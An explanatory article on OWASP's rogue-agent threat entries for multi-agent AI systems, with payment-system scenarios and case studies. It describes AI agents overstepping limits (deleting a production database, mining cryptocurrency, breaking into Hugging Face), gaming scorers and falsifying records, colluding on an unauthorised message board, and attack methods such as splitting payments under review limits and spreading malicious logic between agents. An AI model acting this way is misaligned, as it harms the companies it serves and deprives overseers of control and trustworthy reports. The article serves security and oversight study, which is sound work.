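# Rogue agents in multi-agent systems as an OWASP threat (T13 and ASI10)

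## What OWASP means by a rogue agent

A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside its intended bounds while other agents or people still trust it. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, lists rogue agents as a threat in two documents. *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* catalogues seventeen threats, the thirteenth of which is "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems" (T13). The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the most critical risks, ends with "Rogue Agents" (ASI10). The two entries overlap a good deal, but T13 concerns agents that an adversary has planted or subverted, while OWASP's explanations of ASI10 also cover agents that go wrong without an attack.

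### Agents and the systems they work in

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools, often with memory and its own credentials. For example, a program that reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the invoice is not. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) notes that agents often work under "non-human identities", meaning machine accounts and access keys, which may lack the session-by-session oversight that a person's login gets.

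A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or use one another's outputs. For example, a company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks to the others and combines their results, receives each invoice. It sends the invoice to an approval agent, which checks it against the purchase order and the budget. If the approval agent approves the invoice, the orchestrator passes it to a payment agent, the only one of the three with access to the bank account.

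The payment agent does not check the purchase order again, because the company divided the work so that it wouldn't have to. If the approval agent starts to approve invoices that it should refuse, the payment agent will pay them even though it is working correctly. OWASP therefore tells security teams to study the weaknesses of single agents first, and then how trust between agents spreads those weaknesses through the system.

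### The two documents

Both documents come from the Agentic Security Initiative, a group within OWASP's project on generative AI. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the initiative's output as five connected documents, covering threats, threat modelling, controls, the Top 10 and governance. The initiative published the threat catalogue first, in February 2025, then released the Top 10 and version 1.1 of the catalogue on December 9, 2025. More than 100 specialists contributed to the Top 10, according to OWASP (2025). In the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) called version 1.1 a "minor update" that aligned the catalogue with the Top 10.

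The catalogue is a reference for threat modelling, in which a team goes through a system's design and asks what could go wrong with each part. The Top 10 is for people who need to know where to start.

### T13: a planted or compromised agent

Version 1.1 defines T13 twice. In the summary table, OWASP describes malicious or compromised agents that "operate outside normal monitoring boundaries", where they carry out unauthorised actions or send data out. In the longer description, further on, such agents infiltrate a multi-agent system and exploit its trust mechanisms, workflow dependencies or resources to manipulate decisions, corrupt data or halt the service. OWASP adds that an adversary may introduce a rogue agent on purpose, or one may arise from a compromised component.

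In the payment example, the first kind is a fourth agent that an outsider has secretly added to the workflow. The second kind is the company's own approval agent after somebody has tampered with it. Both definitions involve an adversary.

The phrase about monitoring boundaries could mean that nobody monitors the agent, or that somebody does and its behaviour falls outside what the monitoring treats as normal, which should set off an alarm. OWASP probably means the first, because it warns in the longer description of rogue agents that "remain embedded in workflows unnoticed". OWASP also ties T13 to Excessive Agency, an entry in its older Top 10 for language-model applications that covers software with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. An agent with few permissions can also go rogue, but it can do less.

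The rogue agent entry predates version 1.1. Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026) lists fifteen threats for version 1.0, T1 to T15, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*, a summary of that list, already has rogue agents at T13 with the same link to Excessive Agency. Version 1.1 adds the infectious backdoor, OWASP's term for malicious logic that spreads when other agents consume a compromised agent's output. The new version mentions it in the T13 table entry and gives it a scenario. The scenario cites research from March 2025, a month after the first version came out.

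The added clause makes the agents downstream of a rogue agent suspects too, so a defender can no longer deal with the problem just by finding and removing a single bad participant. If the approval agent's output carried the malicious logic, the company also has to examine the orchestrator and the payment agent, even though nobody attacked either of them directly.

Version 1.1 also added two threats. T16 is the abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate, and T17 is supply chain compromise, in which a harmful model, library or tool gets into an agent from upstream. T17 therefore covers one way that a component becomes compromised and turns into a T13 agent. OWASP did not update an earlier passage, which still states that the catalogue introduces no separate supply chain threat, because the older Top 10 covers the subject.

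### ASI10: what the agent does afterwards

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the initiative, summarises all ten entries of the newer list in his slide deck *Agentic Security* (2026). He describes ASI10 as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows, "acting as autonomous insider threats within agent ecosystems". The slide is labelled "Release Candidate", but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes the same sentence. The comparison with an insider is apt because an insider is dangerous due to access that the organisation gave willingly.

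On a second slide, Sotiropoulos goes further, describing an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and naming repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as causes. Injection here means prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Behavioural drift is a lasting departure from the agent's assigned purpose, even if each action is permitted, and it can happen without an attacker. The launch post also suggests that an agent can go rogue without an attacker. In it, Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce ASI10 with the words "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and give the example of a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database.

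OWASP's entry for ASI10 focuses on what follows an intrusion, and security companies that teach the Top 10 explain it in much the same way. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, prompt injection or supply chain tampering can start the drift, but the entry concerns the loss of behavioural integrity once the agent has begun to diverge. Behavioural integrity means, roughly, that the agent still does the job it was given and stays within its limits. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* also distinguishes the divergence from its cause.

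Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text that makes a payment agent send one payment to the wrong account. The agent's goal has been hijacked. If the company deletes the invoice, but a week later the agent is still diverting money and reporting that all is well, the intrusion is over and the agent itself has become the problem. Under T13, an investigator would ask how the agent became bad. Under ASI10, the investigator would first ask whether the agent is still doing what it was deployed to do, and could ask this without having found any intrusion.

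Snyk's training course *Rogue agents* says that a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable one at a time, so controls that check each action separately will pass them all. For example, every payment an agent makes may be within its permissions, and only the pattern of payments over several weeks shows that it has stopped serving the company.

The newer entry, ASI10, also covers more than multi-agent systems. Sotiropoulos's chart of risks by deployment type applies it to coding tools and single in-house agents as well as networks of agents. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of defences for coding agents, instead rules ASI10 out of scope on the ground that it requires an agent to operate persistently and undetected across an environment, which a coding agent on a single system does not do. That would be a fair reading of T13, but it fits poorly with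 ASI10, which its authors illustrate with a coding agent.

### Telling rogue agents from their neighbours

Several other entries also describe an agent that ends up doing harm. The table below separates them by what has been corrupted in the payment system, because outcomes alone can't distinguish them.

| What is corrupted | Catalogue | Top 10 | In the payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | T6 | ASI01 | Text in an invoice redirects the payment agent |
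| The message | T12 | ASI07 | Someone alters an approval on its way to the payment agent |
| The identity | T9 | ASI03 | An outsider's program passes itself off as the approval agent |
| The delegation process | T14 | ASI03 | A person exploits the hand-offs between agents to get a request through |
| The agent's continuing conduct | T13 | ASI10 | The payment agent keeps diverting money under its own name |

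The Top 10 has no separate entries for identity and delegation. The nearest match for both is ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, because Sotiropoulos's summary of it mentions impersonation between agents and loose delegation.

A useful check is to imagine what would be left without the attacker. If someone tampers with messages in transit, the agents at both ends are sound and behave properly again once the channel is secure. The same is true of T14, where a human adversary exploits the trust between agents. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker passes a request back and forth until the system grants access because it assumes an earlier step validated the request. None of the agents involved has to be malicious. An impostor fails once the system checks identities properly, but the rogue payment agent would pass that check because it is the real payment agent.

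The boundaries between these threats are unclear in places. Under T6, OWASP describes an attacker who adds small sub-goals to an agent's plan until it drifts from its original objectives while its reasoning still looks logical. At some point in that process, the hijacked goal becomes ongoing behavior. In a T14 scenario, an attacker compromises two security agents so that one falsely authenticates the other, but compromised agents inside a trusted system are also the subject of T13. Two examples about personnel software are even harder to separate. OWASP lists a compromised onboarding agent that uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts under T9, identity spoofing, but lists a compromised HR agent that uses payroll permissions to grant fraudulent raises under T13.

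### Misalignment without an attacker

T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", is the related threat that is hardest to distinguish from rogue agents, partly because OWASP describes it in two incompatible ways. In the summary table, T7 arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the longer description, attackers cause it by exploiting prompt injection or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints in pursuit of a goal. The five scenarios that follow are consistent with the table, since none mentions an attacker. In one, a trading agent puts profit targets above regulatory limits. But a later example, about an office assistant, does include an attacker.

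If the table is right, the catalogue classifies an agent that somebody planted or subverted as T13, and an agent that went wrong by itself as T7. ASI10 covers both, since its causes include drift. *Rogue AI Part 1*, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2024, distinguishes malicious, accidental and subverted rogues. In those terms, T13 covers malicious and subverted rogues, while ASI10, as Sotiropoulos explains it, also covers accidental ones.

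Some later writers treat rogue behaviour as entirely accidental. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), which examines agents built with the open-source software OpenClaw, treats it as an internal alignment failure. In its account, an agent on a long task may compress its record of earlier steps to save space and lose an instruction from the user. The agent then plans on a slightly wrong assumption, writes the result to memory and builds the next step on it. A small local mistake grows into a broad deviation while the workflow still looks normal.

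There is a practical reason to group accidental and malicious cases together. The company in the example loses the same money whether its payment agent was subverted or merely drifted, and it may not know which happened when it discovers the problem. According to *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (Cyber Security News, 2026), OWASP's governance report takes the similar view that safety and security stop being separate disciplines once systems have autonomy and tools. Grouping the cases becomes a drawback later, when investigators need to know whether to look for an adversary who may still have access or a fault in the design.

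### Two rogue agents filed elsewhere

The catalogue contains two scenarios that use the words "rogue AI agent" and that OWASP nevertheless files under other threats.

In the "Shadow Agent Deployment" scenario, an attacker exploits weak access controls to create a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials and works undetected, sending out data or making unauthorised transactions. This matches the short definition of T13 almost phrase for phrase. OWASP puts it under T3, privilege compromise, presumably because it illustrates the weak access controls that let the attacker create the agent, whereas T13 covers the agent itself. The scenario fits ASI10 less neatly, because that entry stresses loss of integrity, and an agent built by an attacker never had integrity to lose. It qualifies only because the definition includes the word "malicious".

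In "Behavioral Mimicry Attack", a rogue agent gains trusted access by imitating a legitimate agent's interaction style and decision-making. OWASP files this scenario under T9, which fits the test of what is corrupted, since the deception is about who the agent is. But the first T13 scenario also features an impostor, which poses as a financial approval agent. The difference seems to be that the T9 scenario ends when the agent gains access, while the T13 agent goes on to put fraudulent transactions through the workflow, though a real impostor would do both.

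The OWASP entries work better as labels that can be combined than as exclusive categories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to code 487 public records of agent-related events against the Top 10. It assigns ASI01 where an attacker's content redirected the agent, ASI07 where someone tampered with a message in transit, and ASI10 where an agent behaved harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 received more than one code, and the average was 2.14. Kumar and colleagues derived some of the codes by rule from other labels, which probably adds to the overlap, and they warn against reading the counts as a measure of how common each risk is. Their rule for ASI10 also includes agents that an adversary operates, which broadens the category further.

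OWASP does not include rogue agents in all its lists of agentic risks. AIVSS, its draft scoring system for these risks, has a separate list of ten that omits them. The closest items are multi-agent exploitation and the manipulation of goals and instructions. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes the Top 10 more generally for giving too little detail about how attacks appear in practice.

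*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that the word "rogue" attracts attention but hides the causes that engineers need to know, such as narrow objectives, powerful tools and misconfigured infrastructure. This objection is stronger against ASI10 than against T13, which at least distinguishes a planted agent from a compromised one. Adding a second code beside ASI10 partly addresses the objection by recording how the agent became rogue, if that is known.

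## How a rogue agent does harm in a multi-agent system

A rogue agent can do harm with little power of its own because other agents act on what it sends them. OWASP illustrates T13 with four scenarios, and in all of them much of the damage comes from agents that are working correctly. Each scenario is only a sentence or two long, so the earlier example of a payment company with an orchestrator, an approval agent and a payment agent helps fill in the details.

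### Malicious workflow injection

In this scenario, a rogue agent impersonates a financial approval agent and inserts fraudulent transactions into the workflow. It has no access to the bank account and controls only the messages it sends, so it does this by sending one that looks like an approval.

The payment agent assumes that anything in the form of an approval came from the approval agent, and that somebody has checked every approved invoice. Both assumptions are now false, but the payment agent still sends the money. Its log will show nothing unusual, because the agent received an approval and paid an invoice.

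The company could stop the fraud at the point where the payment agent accepts the approval. An identity check would stop the impostor but not a subverted approval agent. It would be safer for the payment agent to look up the purchase order itself, which would expose a false approval whoever sent it, as long as the rogue agent can't also write purchase orders. However, the company would then do the same check twice, which it divided the work to avoid.

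### Orchestration hijacking

Here the rogue agent controls which agent receives which piece of work. In OWASP's scenario, it routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges and uses their fragmented approvals to avoid manual verification.

For example, suppose a person reviews every payment of $10,000 or more, and approval agents can decide on smaller ones alone. A fraudulent payment of $48,000 would go to a person, so the rogue agent splits it into five payments of $9,600 and sends each one to a different approval agent. Each agent correctly approves its payment because it is under the limit. A check that applied the same limit to the $48,000 total would stop the payments.

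The company assumed that a limit on each payment would also limit how much money could leave without a person seeing it. A single approver might have noticed five payments to the same supplier, but when five agents each see only one payment, none of them can add them up.

The company needs to add up the payments at a point they all pass through, which here is the payment agent or the bank account behind it. It also has to group them by something the rogue agent can't change, such as the receiving account. Some honest suppliers send five invoices in a week, so this check will sometimes hold up a legitimate payment until a person reviews it. Lowering the limit instead would not help much. A limit of $5,000 would catch these five payments but not ten of $4,800, and people would have to review many more legitimate payments.

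The same pattern could arise without a fraudster. If the company judged an agent by how quickly it cleared invoices, the agent might start splitting large ones because small payments don't have to wait for human review. That would fall under ASI10 rather than T13.

### Coordinated agent flooding

In one OWASP scenario, several rogue agents generate excessive task requests at the same time, which overwhelms computing resources and delays critical decisions. The other agents process every request because the system treats all requests from its own agents as genuine.

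The excess doesn't have to be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the approval agent can handle 60 requests an hour and normally receives 40. If five rogue agents each add ten requests an hour, it receives 90, and the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After eight hours, 240 requests are waiting, so a genuine invoice that joins the queue will wait four hours. As with the split payment, ten requests an hour from one agent may look normal, and only the total shows the problem.

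The company could stop the flood at the point where agents submit tasks, by giving each agent a quota or reserving some capacity for urgent decisions. A quota for each agent stops working if a rogue agent can create more agents, as one does in an ASI10 scenario below.

OWASP describes much the same outcome under T4, resource overload, where an attacker triggers many agents at once, and under T14, where an attacker saturates the system with high-priority tasks. In T13, however, the requests come from agents inside the system, so a filter on outside users would miss them.

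*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, found little systematic evidence about attackers who exhaust shared resources. The exception is one study, CORBA, which it cites as direct evidence that an attack can spread blocking behaviour from agent to agent.

### The infectious backdoor cascade

In OWASP's infectious backdoor scenario, one compromised agent in a financial system embeds malicious logic in its reasoning chain, the intermediate steps it writes out to reach a decision. The logic spreads as the agents coordinate, until the company can no longer rely on any of the system's transaction approvals.

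An agent that uses another agent's output as information can also take on instructions hidden in it. OWASP notes elsewhere in the catalogue that AI agents do not separate data from instructions, so an explanation of why one invoice is valid can also change how the agent reading it judges the next invoice.

For related scenarios, OWASP refers readers to *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which reports no experiments of its own. The survey uses the term "infectious backdoor" in only one sentence, about an attack called BLAST, so the evidence for the term comes from the work on that attack.

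*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on agents that were small programs rather than language models. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error, and worked in teams in StarCraft battles and a game called Pursuit. The researchers retrained one member of a team to play normally until a signal appeared in the game, and then to act in ways that led its teammates towards defeat. The attack had a high success rate against teams trained with three different algorithms, and existing defences did not reliably stop it.

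In these experiments, the retrained agent's teammates made bad decisions because it had changed the situation they faced, not because they had acquired the backdoor. Without that agent, they would presumably have played well again. In OWASP's scenario, the malicious logic itself spreads from agent to agent. Fang and colleagues' experiments therefore support the claim that one bad agent can make a team fail, but not that it can make the other agents malicious.

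The survey offers better support under "infectious attacks", where Yu and colleagues list studies in which language-model agents pass malicious content to one another. Prompt Infection and CORBA spread through text, and Agent Smith spreads through images at an exponential rate. The survey defines a backdoor as a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model during training, so these attacks don't qualify. OWASP has in effect taken the name "backdoor" from one line of research and the mechanism from another. The cascade through a company's payment approvals is a plausible extension of the research on infectious attacks, but neither the survey nor the BLAST experiments demonstrate it.

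A company could interrupt the spread at each hand-off. For example, the orchestrator might accept only a decision and an invoice number from the approval agent, not its reasoning, which leaves little room for hidden content. Content that has already spread may survive in other agents' memories and in documents they have written. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery from such attacks much less than how they spread.

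### The ASI10 scenarios

The scenarios that security companies give for ASI10 depend less on trust between agents, and one agent can usually cause the harm alone.

SecureFlag describes a coding agent that reads a poisoned web page, then starts to scan internal files and send data out. Somebody removes the page, and the people in charge assume that this will stop the agent, but it continues. SecureFlag says the agent has learned the behaviour. Reading a page doesn't normally change a language model's parameters, so the instruction must have survived somewhere else, most likely in the agent's memory or in a saved plan. In SecureFlag's account, nobody was comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline. Doing so could have exposed the transfers even if nobody had found the page.

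In another of SecureFlag's scenarios, somebody compromises an automation agent that has access to provisioning tools, which start new servers and software. The agent then creates copies of itself across the network. The copies use up resources, and shutting down one leaves the others running. Because this agent adds new agents rather than corrupting existing ones, as an infectious backdoor does, the company can stop it by setting the provisioning tools to start only agents that a person has requested.

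The last scenario involves no intruder. PointGuard AI describes agents, assigned to minimise costs, that delete production backups because this is the most effective way to save money. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its assigned measure in a way that defeats the purpose. The storage bill falls at once, and nobody misses the backups until something else fails and the company tries to restore its data. By then it's too late to correct the agent, so the safeguard has to come before the deletion, for example by requiring a person to confirm it.

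Snyk compares rogue agents to Knight Capital's automated trading system, which lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a deployment error left old code running on one server. The system was not an AI agent, but the comparison is useful because there was no attacker and every trade was authorised.

The table shows which of the scenarios need an attacker and which need more than one agent.

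| Scenario | Entry | Needs an attacker? | Needs several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious workflow injection | T13 | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestration hijacking | T13 | Not always: a badly chosen target could cause the same splitting | Yes |
| Coordinated agent flooding | T13 | Not always: faulty agents could also send too many requests | Yes |
| Infectious backdoor cascade | T13 | Yes | Yes |
| Data theft that outlasts its source | ASI10 | Yes, to poison the source | No |
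| Unauthorised replicas | ASI10 | Yes, as SecureFlag tells it | One is enough to start |
| Deleted backups | ASI10 | No | No |

The security company Aikido gives approval agents that silently approve unsafe actions as another example of ASI10. This example is closer to T13, because an approval does no harm until another agent acts on it.

Other agents can also make an agent's drift much worse. Snyk gives the hypothetical example of Indexer, an agent that maintains a company's internal search index. After reading a misleading document, Indexer gradually starts ranking files by how often people open them. Security advisories and audit notes rank low and disappear from the search results. A compliance agent, acting correctly on what it can see, relies on the index to certify that its data are complete, and a review misses a known vulnerability.

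Snyk uses the story to separate two kinds of authority, permissions and influence. Indexer's permissions never changed, but its influence grew as more agents came to depend on its output. A company that reviews only permissions would miss this growing dependence, which also makes Indexer harder to remove because every workflow built on the index would break.

### Failures without a rogue agent

Each of these scenarios contains at least one agent that a defender could identify and remove. A common objection to the category is that a multi-agent system can also fail when every agent is working as intended. Yang and colleagues start from this idea. In their running example, an attack brings outside text into a system, and honest agents relay it to another agent that can run code or send email, which then does something nobody authorised. Each step can look valid because the system allows the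 input, the intermediate task seems reasonable and the final instruction comes from a legitimate sender. The violation becomes clear only when somebody traces the request back to its source.

They also cite research in which individually truthful reports lead a group of agents to a false conclusion. For example, one agent might report that a supplier has always delivered on time, and another that its prices are the lowest. If neither mentions that the supplier changed owners last month, the group may approve a large advance that it should have refused, and checking each report for accuracy would not prevent the mistake.

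Most of this research still involves an adversary, either outside the system or among its members, so a defender of OWASP's approach could argue that the task is to find that adversary. This argument is weaker for another of Yang and colleagues' examples, in which pieces of information that are each safe to release reveal a secret when combined.

Agents can jointly reveal private information even when there is no attacker, every agent follows its rules, and none has drifted. In a hypothetical personnel system, one agent may release the average salary of a team of five, which is $80,000. Another may release the average for the four members other than the manager, which is $70,000. The team earns $400,000 in total and the four earn $280,000, so anyone who sees both averages can work out that the manager earns $120,000.

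OWASP covers failures of this general kind under other entries. Its example for T5, cascading hallucinations, is an agent that mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, after which other agents validate the mistake and act on it. ASI08 in the Top 10 covers what Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines. The salary example fits neither entry well, because both figures are correct.

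It is hard to tell from the research so far how often interaction between agents causes failures. Yang and colleagues propose testing this by removing the interaction and seeing whether the failure remains. By this test, the split payment is a true multi-agent failure, because a single agent given the whole $48,000 payment would have referred it to a person. The deleted backups are not, because the agent would delete them even if it worked alone. Of the 44 evaluations Yang and colleagues audited, 21 studied failures that a single agent could also show, and only six of those compared results with and without the interaction. One of the better-controlled studies, on prompt fragments that are harmful only in combination, tested them both separately and together.

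Even with those gaps in the evidence, the objection identifies a kind of failure that the rogue-agent category misses. Calling an agent rogue puts the fault in that agent, so the natural response is to find it and quarantine it. In the salary case there is no rogue agent to quarantine, and replacing either agent with a perfect one would not stop the leak, because the fault is in the rules about what the two agents may release between them. An investigator who began by looking for a rogue agent could clear them both and leave the leak open.

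## Real incidents compared with the definition

This section compares OWASP's definitions with the conduct of real agents in incidents at Replit, Alibaba and OpenAI. For each incident, it describes the agent's task, what the agent did, whether there was an attacker, whether several agents took part, and whether the conduct persisted or involved concealment.

### Replit: one incident under two labels

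Replit's coding agent builds software from plain-language requests. According to OWASP, in 2025 it hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP mentions no attacker or second agent. It blames too little separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), and unvalidated prompts.

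Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit incident to illustrate ASI10, but the threat catalogue lists it under supply chain attacks, which it attributes to adversaries. No adversary tampered with Replit's agent. The other scenario under that heading fits the description well, since an attacker put a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon's Q coding agent and Amazon unknowingly published it.

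T7, on misaligned behaviour, would have been a better match than supply chain compromise. OWASP's summary table does say that supply chain compromise can bring "vulnerable" or "otherwise harmful" components into an agent, and a company that builds on Replit's product might see the whole agent as such a component. But on that more charitable reading, almost any fault in a purchased agent would count as a supply chain attack.

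The Replit incident does not sensibly fit T13, which is narrower than ASI10, because only one agent was involved and nobody had planted or subverted that agent. A company counting rogue agents would therefore include Replit under ASI10 but not under T13.

The case for concealment is also weak, because OWASP says the agent produced the false results to hide its failure but gives no evidence of that purpose. An agent that had just invented a database could have invented test results in the same way. If so, the Replit incident is an example of an unreliable agent with too much access, and calling the agent "rogue" adds little to that description.

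### ROME: unauthorised actions during training

ROME is a language model that a team at Alibaba trained to work as an agent, writing and running code in a sandbox. *Let It Flow* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the model, describes what happened during its reinforcement learning.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so the team compared the alert times with its training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started those actions itself.

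In the most striking case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the processors meant for training. Neither action was in the task prompts or necessary to complete the tasks.

Wang and colleagues call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. An instrumental action is normally a step towards some goal, but they do not explain how mining would have helped the agent finish a task. They also do not say how often the agent mined, how much it mined or where the proceeds went. They rule out the prompts as the cause, but do not say whether they checked the other material the agent loaded, such as software packages, for instructions from an outsider.

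The paper reports no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide. The conduct recurred across separate training runs, probably because training had given the model a tendency to act this way. In the ASI10 scenarios, by contrast, a single agent keeps misbehaving.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a shared message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face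 incident and the road ahead* (2026). The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

#### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers learned when OpenAI allowed them to investigate at the company for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

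They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could interview OpenAI's researchers and request data, but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. When the investigators pointed out this gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which brought the coverage to a little over 90%.

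OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others, and it withheld some figures to protect intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

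OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. This excluded the first message boards, which appeared in May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

#### How the agents cooperated

The main board began when one agent concluded that its exercise was impossible and left a request for help where others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

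The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, which could show who had sent an order but not whether any person had authorised it.

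Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but might show the others how the scoring worked. Coordination also broke down at times. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

In an example from OpenAI, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

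This case is closer to OWASP's infectious backdoor than the StarCraft experiments were, because the influence passed through messages between language-model agents. However, nobody had planted malicious logic. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and many were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. The investigators could not measure how much the board contributed, because that would have required running the same agents without it, and they had no access to the main model.

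#### Why they joined

Much of the activity came from agents with exercises they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 exercises, but these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they obtained each flag, so they did not rely on this method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

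Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to label the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. The classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, assignments or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the large gap suggests that most agents joined for their score rather than because another agent told them to.

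Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

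#### Concealment and persistence

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified small parts of those records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Signs of hiding from people were rare and weak, although some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. The agents were therefore deceptive, but little evidence suggests they were trying to escape human oversight.

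The conduct also returned after OpenAI interrupted it. On July 6 the company replaced the service that hosted an earlier message board, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents began communicating again. The agents in the later transcripts started on July 7 or later, so they had no old messages to read and seem to have invented the board again. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* instead describes this as the agents rebuilding their network.

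OpenAI attributes the habit to training. It found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from teaching agents to work in teams. If so, the tendency was in the model itself, as with ROME, and deleting the messages could not remove it.

OpenAI staff had also seen warning signs but let the work continue. One team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using a message board, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

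#### What remains uncertain

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled them. The broad facts, such as the existence of the board and the number of messages, are much more reliable than the classifications of motive.

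It is also unclear to what extent the agents believed that requests on the board were legitimate instructions. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, and one researcher suggested this could explain their behaviour, but the question was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspect an outside process ended the runs, so nobody knows how the agents would have used what they had found.

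### How well the definitions fit

| | Replit | ROME | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write software | Complete training tasks with code and tools | Solve hacking exercises in a specified way |
| Conduct | Deleted a production database | Opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | Broke into another company while trying to cheat |
| Attacker? | None reported | None found | No person directed the attack |
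| Several agents? | No | No cooperation reported | About 1,200 on the board |
| Persistence? | One episode | Recurred across runs | Lasted for days and returned after an interruption |
| Concealment? | False test results, purpose unclear | None reported | Some falsified records, mainly to fool the scorer |

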